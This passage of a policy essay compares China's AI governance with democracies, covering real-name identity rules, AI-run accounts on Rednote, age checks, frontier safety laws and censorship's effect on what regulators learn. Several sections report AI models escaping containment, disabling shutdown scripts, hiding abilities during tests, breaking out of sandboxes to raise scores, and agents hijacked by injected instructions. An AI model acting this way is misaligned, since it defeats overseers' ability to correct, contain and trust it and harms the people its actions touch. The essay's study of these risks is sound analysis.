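Chinese Human Rights Defenders (CHRD), a network of activists, argues in its statement *China* (2026) that the state still keeps control at every stage. The identifiers are permanent, the rules encourage their use for taxes, travel, digital currency and logins, and no independent body oversees the system. CHRD fears that officials could more easily connect a person's finances, movements and online activity, and expects the rules to erode what online anonymity remains. CHRD and ARTICLE 19 had already warned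 in *China’s Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025) that the earlier service would restrict expression and hinder human rights work.

Both sides are partly right because they are talking about different observers. The rules hide information from shops, apps and advertisers. The bans on linking and profiling apply to companies that provide identity services, but no equivalent ban covers the police or the operator of the ledger. Bodies that verify identities must also keep complete records of the process for audits. It is unclear from the text whether anyone records each later use of an identity, and knowing this would settle much of the dispute.

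*WeIdentity 规范* (张, 陈 and 胡) sets out a technical design for a similar system developed at the Chinese online bank WeBank. One of the system's goals is to prevent any third party from working out a person's real-life identity. The November rules contain no such requirement.

### AI-run accounts on Rednote

Rednote, like other Chinese platforms, has to verify its users' identities, yet it dealt with more than 800,000 AI-run accounts between January and April 2026, according to OCPL. Rednote also found nearly 150,000 fake posts made with AI. Li (2026) reports in *RedNote targets AI-run accounts with new governance rules* that software on these accounts writes and publishes posts, then generates comments, private messages and group chats to look like a real user, and that the platform announced in March it would ban the worst offenders.

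Real-name rules can't prevent this by themselves, because they establish who registered an account, not who is using it. Someone can verify an account and then let software run it. An operator can buy verified accounts or use other people's phone numbers. OCPL doesn't say how many of the 800,000 accounts fell into each group.

祝 interviewed Liu Xing, Rednote's head of AI governance, in November. *小红书最新披露：超18万篇AI虚假笔记被处置，配合警方抓捕犯罪团伙6人* (祝, 2026) reports that one operator may run from dozens to more than a hundred accounts. Liu said that banned operators can start again with new accounts for as long as the underground trade survives. This is direct evidence that real-name registration does not yet keep banned operators off the platform.

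Rednote therefore looks at behaviour, such as whether accounts post at machine-like intervals, resemble or promote one another, or avoid declaring AI use when they should. Because a post may break no rule on its own, Rednote treats it as evidence about a whole group of accounts. These methods would work just as well in a country without real-name registration.

Identity matters more once the police get involved. Liu said that a platform can only ban an account, and that legal consequences deter people from faking. Rednote passed leads about face-swapping and fake celebrity videos to the police, who arrested six people. In the same year, Rednote acted on 181,000 posts that impersonated celebrities, invented experiences or used fake personas, so arrests are still rare.

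Real-name registration may still keep the number of fake accounts down. Facebook, which normally asks for no identity document at sign-up, disabled about a billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2025. Per user, that is more than a hundred times Rednote's rate. The comparison is very rough, because Facebook's total includes accounts it blocked within minutes of registration, while Rednote's covers only accounts run by AI.

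Identity checks also appear to make fake accounts more expensive. In 2025 researchers at Cambridge University published an index of what sellers charge for the text-message verification needed to open one. The average was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. The researchers attributed the high prices partly to costly SIM cards and rules that require identity documents to buy them. Japan and Australia are democracies, so a country can make fake accounts more expensive without controlling what people read.

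### South Korea's real-name law

South Korea is the best test of real-name rules, because it introduced and then abolished them while remaining a democracy. From July 2007 the largest websites had to verify people's identities before letting them post. In 2009 the government extended the rule to all sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day, about 150 sites. As in China, users could still post under a nickname.

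The government wanted to reduce abuse. By its own counts, malicious comments fell from just under 16 percent of all comments to just under 14 percent soon after the law took effect, and by only about one more percentage point over the following year. In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho, Kim and Acquisti (2012) found a larger drop in swearing and similar conduct, of as much as 30 percent overall. But the change came mainly from people who rarely commented, and the heaviest commenters hardly changed their behaviour.

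These results don't necessarily conflict, since researchers and officials defined abuse differently. They suggest that a real-name rule works best on casual offenders. Such a rule may help against someone who posts a deepfake on impulse, but it offers less protection against people who produce deepfakes as a business.

The law also gave foreign services an advantage. In 2009 Google disabled video uploads and comments on YouTube's Korean version rather than verify users' identities. Users could still upload and comment by choosing another country in their settings.

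In July 2011 hackers stole data on about 35 million people, including names, phone numbers and national registration numbers, from SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. South Korea had about 50 million people at the time. The law wasn't the only reason Korean websites collected registration numbers, but it required them to hold more of the kind of data that thieves wanted.

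The Constitutional Court struck the law down unanimously in August 2012. It found no clear evidence that illegal posts had fallen significantly, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites. The authorities could already trace offenders through internet addresses and punish them, and victims could seek removal or damages. The court weighed this modest benefit against the deterrent effect on lawful speech, the exclusion of people without a Korean registration number, and the danger of data leaks. In 2021 it also struck down a separate real-name rule that applied to news sites during elections.

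China's firewall leaves users with fewer foreign services to move to, which removes one of the problems the court identified. In this respect, information control makes identity control more effective. The other problems remain, and Chinese courts are unlikely to examine them in the same way.

### Age checks in China, Britain and Australia

Democracies have also recently tried to keep children off services, a more limited aim than policing everyone's speech. Chen and Xu, in *State, Society, and Market*, argue that China's system grew mainly out of parents' worries about gaming, and that officials later reused its tools for video apps and generative AI. The 2023 Interim Measures require AI providers to keep minors from becoming over-reliant on or addicted to their services. The draft would have applied this duty to users of all ages.

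Chen and Xu argue that a state-issued identity for every citizen lets a service check a user's age instantly, while children elsewhere can often just click a button saying they are over 18. They admit that many determined users get around the Chinese system.

Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors' share of the time spent on its domestic games fell from 6.4 percent in September 2020 to 0.7 percent a year later, after the government tightened its limits. That share includes only time on accounts registered to minors, so a child playing on a grandparent's account would be counted as an adult.

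An earlier limit, set in 2019, restricted under-18s in China to 90 minutes of play on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, examined more than 7 billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell after the limit. Their data didn't identify players' ages, so they could have missed a fall among minors, and the 2021 rules were stricter. Still, the study is one of the few outside measurements of an identity-based rule in China, and it doesn't support the official account of success.

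Britain has required age checks on pornography and some other harmful content since 25 July 2025. Users can prove their age with an identity document, a credit card, or a face scan that estimates how old they are. According to the analytics company Similarweb, average daily British visits to Pornhub fell from 3.2 million in July to 2 million in early August. Pornhub's owner later put the fall at 77 percent.

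Some of those visitors went elsewhere or hid their location. Daily VPN use in Britain roughly doubled within weeks, then partly fell back, according to the regulator Ofcom. Some users fooled a face scan on the chat service Discord with a video game character. Lang and colleagues (2025) found that under similar laws in American states, searches for Pornhub, which had mostly withdrawn from those states, fell by 51 percent, while searches for a rival that ignored the laws rose by 48 percent. The British traffic figures can't show how many of the missing visitors were children, because adults who don't want to identify themselves also stay away.

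Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The law forbids platforms to make a government identity document the only way to prove age, so many estimate age from face scans or behaviour. By mid-January 2026, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the online safety regulator, eSafety. That is more than one account for every child in the affected age group, so the total must include many spare or unused accounts.

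In a survey of parents that eSafety published in March, the proportion who said their under-16 child had an account had fallen from about half to about a third. That is a substantial fall in a few months, though most children who had accounts apparently kept them. Australia also applied age-check duties to companion chatbots from March 2026, under industry codes that aim to keep sexual and self-harm content from minors.

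Age checks have already led to leaks. In October 2025 Discord said hackers had breached a customer service contractor and may have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which users had sent to challenge decisions about their age. The breach was far smaller than the Korean one, but it occurred within months of the British rules. The danger will grow as more services collect documents.

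Britain and Australia have achieved measurable effects without a national identity system, and their regulators and outside companies have published figures others can use to estimate the results. China probably has the technical means to do better, particularly if apps start using the age markers that its network identity service can supply, but it has not published a comparable measure of how many children still get past its controls.

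### Proving age or personhood without a name

Cryptography offers another way to do most of what verified identities do. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, from organisations including OpenAI, Microsoft and Harvard, proposed credentials that show that a user is a real person without revealing which one. The proposal requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to link a person's activity across sites, even if the issuer and the sites cooperate.

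Suppose a government office issues such a credential to a woman called Mei. Her phone creates a secret key, *k*, and the office checks her identity and signs the key without seeing it. When she joins a site called *s*, her phone computes a pseudonym:

*P* = *F*(*k*, *s*)

The function *F* always gives the same result for the same inputs but can't practically be reversed. Her phone then sends *P* with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the site verify that *P* comes from a key the office has signed but reveals nothing else.

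If the site bans Mei, she can't return with a fresh account, because her phone will always compute the same *P* for that site. Another site has a different *s*, so her pseudonym there is different too, and the two sites can't tell that they have the same user. To allow age checks, the office also signs her date of birth, and the proof shows only that she was born before a certain date. The office knows that it gave her a credential but not where she uses it.

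A site could use anonymous credentials to keep out children, enforce bans and limit each person to one account. An operator who wanted a hundred accounts on Rednote would need a hundred people's credentials. But the police could not use the credentials to find the person who posted a deepfake, because they are designed to hide users' identities. The police would have to rely on internet addresses, payment records and detective work.

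The credential also can't show that a person is at the keyboard. Mei could rent hers out or give it to an AI agent, and Rednote's experience suggests many people would. The cap still makes abuse more expensive, because each rented credential supports only one account per site. The cap is weaker if there are several issuers, since a person with credentials from five of them could open five accounts on a site. Adler and colleagues still prefer several issuers, because a single issuer would have too much power over who can take part online.

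Much of this technology is already available. Since 2010, German identity cards have been able to generate a separate pseudonym for each website. The European Commission published the design for an age-checking app in July 2025, and EU countries must offer their citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Google has released software for zero-knowledge age proofs. World, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises to issue proof of personhood. Regulators in several countries have restricted it over its handling of that data.

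The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argues that zero-knowledge proofs don't remove the main objections to digital identity checks. People without the right documents or a recent phone may lose access, and sites may start asking for proof of age or identity where they never did before. Cheap, private checks could make such requests more common, because users would have less reason to refuse them.

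The system also depends on the issuer's honesty. A government could deny credentials to people it dislikes, or create credentials for people who don't exist and use them for propaganda. Sites couldn't detect the false ones, because the proof shows only that the issuer signed them. The danger is greater where no court or independent auditor can inspect the issuer.

China could add unlinkable pseudonyms to its November system and still run age checks, caps and bans. But the police could then no longer use the identity system to trace posts, and tracing posts is its most important use for controlling speech.

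## Rules on dangerous capabilities and loss of control

Filing, labels, removals and identity checks act on what the public can see and who posted it. Severe AI dangers can arise earlier, while a model is still inside a company or a test. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, describes two cases. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from OpenAI's control and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the barriers of a test environment run by the British government's AI Security Institute. Labels and real-name accounts would not have prevented either case. To prevent such events, a state has to know what laboratories are building and be willing to stop a project it would otherwise like to succeed.

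### What the binding rules leave out

Article 2 of China's 2023 Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. After companies and academics commented on the broader April 2023 draft, the drafters narrowed it, partly to encourage research and industrial use.

Under this exemption, a laboratory can train a model that finds security flaws in software and use it for months to write code and help build its successor without filing anything with the CAC. The laboratory must file only when it opens the model to the public, and even then the tests cover content, not dangerous capabilities. Releasing the model to a few chosen business partners may not require filing either, since partners are arguably not the public.

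Ethics review is one important limit on the research exemption. Since December 2023, universities, institutes and companies have had to submit certain kinds of research to an ethics committee, and outside experts must re-examine the riskiest projects, including some highly autonomous decision systems. Measures issued in April 2026 require advance review of AI projects in particular, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the AI Safety in China newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI.

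These reviews begin with the institution's own committee, which may not want to stop its colleagues. Such a check can fail, as it did with He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. He forged the ethics approval for his experiment, and the authorities acted only after MIT Technology Review had exposed the project. A Chinese court jailed him for three years, but the state had learned of the experiment too late to prevent it.

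The Cybersecurity Law does not appear to close the gap. An amendment in force since January 2026 deals with AI directly, but AI Safety in China describes the change as a policy signal that creates no new binding duties for developers.

### Guidance, commitments and law

Chinese policy on severe risks consists mostly of documents that companies may follow or ignore.

| Instrument | What it adds on severe AI risks | Force |
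|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law, revised 2024 | Covers prevention as well as response, and lets officials suspend business activity that could make an emergency worse | Binding, but not specific to AI |
| National emergency plan, 2025 | Lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics | Directs government bodies |
| AI emergency response guidelines, September 2025 | Classify and grade AI incidents, without explicitly addressing frontier risks | Voluntary |
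| Ethics review rules, 2023 and 2026 | Require advance review of some AI research | Binding |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Tell developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour | Government guidelines |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Describes loss of control, weapons misuse and automated cyberattacks, with suggested countermeasures | Guidance |
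| China AI Safety and Development Association, 2025 | Represents China in international discussions | No power over companies |
| Company safety commitments, 2024 and 2025 | Promise testing and risk management | Voluntary |

The most detailed account of the dangers is in *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 wrote under the CAC's guidance. The committee reports that some models have altered or disabled the shutdown script when told to stop. It says others have hidden their abilities when they recognised a test, or broken out of an isolated environment into real systems to raise their scores. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that the pace and direction of the technology may exceed what people can foresee and control.

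These dangers worry safety researchers in California and London, and Chinese officials have been adding them to their own list of AI risks. The first version of the list, in September 2024, said a future AI might copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control.

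The framework is only guidance, and its first stated priority is promoting AI innovation. But Chinese guidance sometimes becomes compulsory. The content standard that now governs filing began as a technical document from the same committee in February 2024 and became a national standard 21 months later. The committee has since set up a working group on AI safety, according to AI Safety in China. In November 2026 officials were preparing safety standards that would cover AI from development to deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of news reports that gives no timetable.

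The China AI Safety and Development Association is the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, describe it as a coalition of existing bodies, with Tsinghua University at its centre, that speaks for China abroad and advises the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it doesn't test models itself, but some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. Their tests cover risks ranging from harm to the national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of this testing hard to judge.

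Chinese companies have also made voluntary commitments. Zhipu AI, now also called Z.ai, signed the ones that leading developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a group of Chinese firms signed a domestic set that December. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek was missing from the second domestic round and that none of the Chinese signatories had met the Seoul commitments. Compliance elsewhere was patchy too. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, but it is a state-backed institute, not one of the companies whose models lead the market.

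### Stopping a company without a court

The best argument for an authoritarian advantage in frontier safety is that if the leadership decided a model was too dangerous, it could stop the company first and find the legal basis afterwards. This argument doesn't depend on any of these documents.

Ant Group's case shows how quickly Chinese authorities can stop a company's plans. Its shares were due to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020, in an offering worth about $34 billion that would have been the largest ever. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech. On 2 November regulators summoned him and Ant's top executives, and the next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing without any court being involved. Ant apologised to investors and spent the next two and a half years restructuring under supervision.

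A wider crackdown followed. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba, Ant's affiliate, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion). That July the CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi, days after the company listed in New York. The government also barred tutoring companies from making a profit on school subjects, which destroyed most of the industry.

A Chinese AI laboratory ordered to halt a training run would have little chance of resisting. Its cloud provider and the app stores would comply with the state, and it could not count on the courts or the press. Leaving the country might not help either. The AI agent company Manus closed its Chinese offices in 2025 and moved to Singapore, and Meta then bought it for more than $2 billion. China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal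 Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the authorities had also stopped the two co-founders from leaving China.

According to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026), China ordered the American company Meta to undo its purchase of Singapore-based Manus after the deal had closed. By June 2026, Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus. Manus announced in August that it would operate independently again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

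An American official who wanted to stop a training run would first need a law that allowed it, and the company could ask a judge to suspend the order. The US government can act abruptly against a laboratory, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in 2026, but that dispute went to court. The Chinese procedure has an advantage when a danger might develop in days.

### Whether the state would use this power

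Neither Ant nor Manus was an AI safety case. The state moved against Manus to keep its talent and technology from going to the United States. With Ant, regulators did have a financial concern. The company had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only about 2 percent of them on its own books, leaving banks to bear the losses. But Ant's lending was already known when the securities regulator approved the listing, less than two weeks before it was stopped, and the main new event was Ma's speech.

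An emergency stop for AI would work only if officials knew about the danger. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, the bodies that can evaluate frontier models in both China and the United States are not the ones with authority over companies. China has begun to build up its testing. The state-led safety benchmark for large models that Chen (2026) reported in July, in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, covers problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. One state-backed tester has also added frontier risks to its benchmark.

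Officials would also have to care enough about the danger, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Xi's speeches and the governance framework describe loss of control as a serious risk, and the government backs the scientists who warn about it. But a state research institute ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, according to AI Safety in China. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. Chinese evaluations have mostly focused on compliance with domestic law and values, while foreign ones put more weight on frontier risks.

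The greatest obstacle is probably the risk of falling further behind. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power and was about two years behind. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains China's support for open-weight models as a response to this shortage. Developers around the world improve the models for free, Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them, and the government and army can run them on classified data without depending on a foreign supplier. If China ordered its laboratories to hold back their best models, it would lose some of these benefits, and American laboratories would presumably carry on.

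The platform crackdown suggests that the state may relax its controls when growth suffers. By 2022, with the economy weak and technology shares far below their peak, leaders were promising to support platform companies again. Ma sat in the audience when Xi met private business leaders in February 2025. A pause on AI would have to survive the same pressure for longer, with no visible disaster to justify it.

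Three events in 2026 came closer to being safety cases.

In the summer the commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models. According to Cheung and Wang, officials at those meetings raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence, so they were at least partly worried about losing the technology to foreigners. Chinese scholars have proposed further rules, though neither these nor the officials' ideas are yet law. Chen Bing of Nankai University would let companies release basic models after a simple filing, require a security assessment for frontier models, and keep the most sensitive ones closed or nearly closed. Huang Li would ban publishing any model whose parameters could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

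Then in August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it described as nearly as good as the best public American models at coding and cybersecurity. It first gave the model only to trusted partners, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Z.ai presented the delay, which lasted about two months, as its own decision. By late October anyone could download the model.

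In the same month, China's commerce ministry published draft export controls. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of AI technology for discovering vulnerabilities. This is the closest China has come to a binding rule on a dangerous capability. But the draft exempts published technology, so it would presumably not cover GLM-5.3.

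An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the parameters of such models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them at a scale that could threaten China. That may be true of large operations, but it is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because a criminal group could rent enough machines to run one copy and use it to search for a flaw.

### Tests of Chinese and American safeguards

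The available tests suggest that Chinese models resist dangerous requests less well than American ones, so control over content may not carry over to safety. However, some of these tests come from interested parties, and others measure different things.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, published the most direct comparison in September 2025. It ran three DeepSeek models against four American ones, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. Two results concerned safeguards:

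- When testers used a common method of getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8 percent.
- Testers also hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while doing a task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the American frontier models. In simulation the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

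CAISI has a national interest in the outcome, and the US commerce secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI tested copies of DeepSeek's models on its own machines, without any extra filters that DeepSeek may run on its own service. This is a fair test of an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can do the same. Companies and models have changed a lot since then, and the exact figures are from 2025. The results still suggest that a company can satisfy strict content rules while having weak protection against serious misuse.

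The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades companies instead of models. For its December 2025 AI Safety Index, eight outside experts judged eight companies on 35 indicators, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D and Alibaba a D-minus, but the American companies Meta and xAI also received a D. The gap therefore separates three American companies from the other five, which regime type does not easily explain. The index also relies heavily on what companies disclose, so a Chinese firm that tests thoroughly in private would score badly.

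Leading Chinese AI companies publish very few safety results. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, summarises a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 models had a published safety result that reviewers could match to them, and only nine had one by launch. The reviewers found no safety disclosure at all for 813. SemiAnalysis didn't count American releases in the same way, and the Chinese total presumably includes many minor versions, which matter less. Chinese law doesn't require companies to publish anything about dangerous capabilities, so the low figure is to be expected.

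Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that tests models from several countries, which avoids some of the national rivalry. In May 2026, its *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August, Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. The escapes by OpenAI's agents and by Kimi K3 are consistent with these findings. Neither political system has produced laboratories that can reliably contain their own models.

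### Frontier laws in Europe and the United States

China writes most of its AI rules faster than democracies do, but the EU and several American states were the first to pass binding laws on frontier safety.

| | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, normally above 10^25 training operations | Companies with over $500 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations | Similar to California |
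| Main duties | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
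| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

California's law covers developers' internal use of their models, which China's Interim Measures do not. The largest developers must regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from that use. Developers must report an imminent danger of death or serious injury within 24 hours. The EU's AI Act, like the Chinese rules, exempts research before a model goes on the market. But a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can be well before release.

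The EU also has a power that proponents of the authoritarian advantage tend to assume only China has. If a model poses a serious systemic risk, the Commission can order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission would have to give reasons, and the provider can challenge the order in court. This process would be slower than China's treatment of Ant, but companies would know in advance what might trigger it. California and New York have no equivalent power. Their laws punish a company for hiding or breaking its own safety rules, but let the company decide whether to release a model.

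There is very little enforcement to compare because the Commission has had its powers for only four months and New York's law has not yet taken effect. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) notes that EU lawmakers postponed the separate duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those delays don't affect the frontier duties, but they show how industry pressure can push back deadlines after a law has passed.

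In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with a high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The dispute shows a difficulty with the law's design, because the company that writes a framework is also the first to interpret ambiguous wording in it. The maximum fine of $1 million would also be trivial for OpenAI.

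The federal government has added few binding rules. A June 2026 executive order began a classified process for evaluating models' cyber capabilities, but Asia Society describes the process as voluntary, contested and incomplete.

Voluntary restraint has proved just as fragile in America as in China. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training or release of more powerful models if its safety measures failed to keep up with their abilities, the firmest promise of its kind from a leading laboratory. In February 2026 the company dropped the unilateral commitment, arguing that stopping alone would do little good if less careful competitors kept going. Similar reasoning discourages Beijing from holding back its own laboratories. California's law did not prevent the change, because it lets a company rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the revision within 30 days.

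## How censorship affects what regulators learn

A state that can stop a laboratory within days must first learn that something has gone wrong there. The people who know first, such as engineers, managers and local officials, often have something to lose by reporting it.

### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998) that people who fear a ruler hide their opposition, so the ruler can't tell how much support he has, and further repression only makes them hide it better. He called this the dictator's dilemma. Wintrobe was writing about political support, but officials who fear their superiors have the same reason to hide a bad harvest or an industrial accident.

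In 1958, local officials in China were under pressure to show that Mao's Great Leap Forward was working. They exaggerated their harvests so much that the government announced 375 million tonnes of grain, when the real figure was about 200 million. The state took its share of the grain based on these false reports, which worsened a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

In *Juking the Stats?* (2016), the political scientist Jeremy Wallace looked for similar behaviour in modern statistics by comparing the economic growth that Chinese provinces reported with the growth in their electricity use, which officials had less reason to falsify. Reported growth exceeded growth in electricity use by a wider margin in years when a province's top leaders changed, when good figures matter most for promotions. A shift to industries that use less power could explain a gap, but not why it widened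 in those years. Chinese leaders knew about the problem. Li Keqiang, later the premier, told the American ambassador in 2007 that provincial growth figures were "man-made" and that he preferred to look at electricity, rail freight and bank lending.

In a later book, *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts* (2022), Wallace argued that judging officials by a few numbers also leads them to neglect problems the numbers don't measure, such as pollution and corruption. The removal totals in campaigns against AI misuse may encourage the same neglect.

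Martin Dimitrov's *Dictatorship and Information* (2023) draws on archives from communist Bulgaria and on Chinese sources to describe several ways authoritarian governments reduce their ignorance, including informers, confidential news reports that state journalists write for officials, and letters of complaint. Complaints are especially useful because people volunteer them and because they reveal discontent before it turns into protest. But people complain only while they expect an answer. In Bulgaria the number of complaints fell during the 1980s, and Dimitrov reads this as a sign that citizens had lost faith in the government, which collapsed in 1989. On that reading, a regulator would have been wrong to take the decline as good news.

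The confidential reports also show that a government can hide an accident from the public and still know about it. But censorship removes a check on whether those reports are true.

### Why rulers tolerate some criticism

If public criticism helps a government find its own failures, the government has a reason not to censor everything. The best-known evidence that China's censors are selective in this way comes from a 2013 article by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts. They collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites soon after the posts appeared, and later checked whether censors had deleted each one. Censors had deleted about 13 percent of the posts.

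The researchers then compared the deletion rate during sudden bursts of posts about particular events with the usual rate for each topic. During bursts about protests and other collective action, the rate rose by 27 percentage points on average. During bursts about government policy it hardly changed, even when the posts were harshly critical. For collective action, censors deleted posts that supported the government as well as posts that opposed it.

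Since the topics differed in many ways, the three researchers then ran an experiment, which they published in 2014. They opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites and submitted about 1,200 posts with randomly varied content. Censors deleted posts about real protests much more often than posts about other events, but didn't single out criticism of leaders or allegations of corruption. The researchers also set up a Chinese social media site and learned how the censorship tools worked by asking the company that supplied its software how to censor it.

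Two formal models explain why such a policy might suit a government. In Peter Lorentzen's *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014), journalists who expose corrupt local officials help the central government, because other officials then behave better. But citizens also learn from the news how widespread discontent is, and too much bad news could persuade them that a revolt would succeed. The government therefore does best by allowing some bad news and adjusting the amount to the level of social tension. In Jidong Chen and Yiqing Xu's model (2017), citizens discuss policy in public while the government watches. If the discussion reveals a shared grievance, the government changes the policy before they act. If they disagree, each learns that few would join a protest, and the government is safer than before.

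Other researchers think the studies overstate China's tolerance. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky (2019) noted that the government had invited comments on some of the policies discussed in the 2013 data. When they took this into account, the evidence that censors tolerated uninvited criticism was much weaker. By contrast, Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu (2017) studied 13.2 billion posts from the platform Weibo and found that large numbers of posts about protests had survived. They also found that posts about corruption helped to predict which officials the state would later charge, so the posts held information a government could use.

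All these data come from 2009 to 2013, before Xi Jinping tightened control of the media. Researchers at Sun Yat-sen University counted 175 investigative journalists in China in 2017, roughly half as many as six years earlier.

If censors applied the same selective pattern to AI, they would usually leave up complaints about a faulty chatbot but delete posts that might lead to street protests, for example over jobs lost to driverless taxis. They might delete news of a serious accident or leave it up. In the 2013 study, the posts that censors treated as collective action included rumours that sent people rushing to buy iodised salt after the Fukushima nuclear accident. If news about an escaped AI agent caused similar alarm, censors would have reason to delete it just when officials most needed accurate reports. In Lorentzen's model, too, the government allows less bad news as tension rises.

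Chatbot censorship in China is less selective than post deletion, since chatbots refuse some requests that merely criticise the government. Liu and colleagues note that it is also harder to see, because outsiders can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who asked sees a refusal.

### How news of an AI failure reaches a regulator

Suppose an AI agent at a laboratory in Shenzhen breaks into a hospital's database while running a task. Before the government can change a rule in response, someone has to notice the break-in, someone has to report or publish it, and the report has to reach an official who can act.

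The laboratory may not notice, because it runs a huge number of agents and nobody reads most of their logs. If an engineer does notice, the engineer's report still has to go through managers who may prefer to fix the problem quietly. Companies everywhere have this incentive, particularly before a product launch or a sale of shares. A Chinese company has another reason to keep quiet, because regulators can suspend its service without going to court.

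The hospital may discover the break-in instead and tell the city government. But city officials may have subsidised the laboratory and may fear that Beijing will blame them. A patient or a journalist could still get the news to Beijing by publishing it, unless censors removed the story first.

China's experience with epidemics shows that fear can undermine even a reporting system built to bypass local officials. After hiding the early spread of SARS, the government set up an online system in 2004 that let hospitals report suspicious infections directly to national authorities. The New York Times reported in 2020 that when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, hospitals deferred to local health officials, who kept the cases out of the system. Disease control officials in Beijing learned of the outbreak after someone leaked two internal documents online. Around the same time, Wuhan police reprimanded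 a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues in a chat group.

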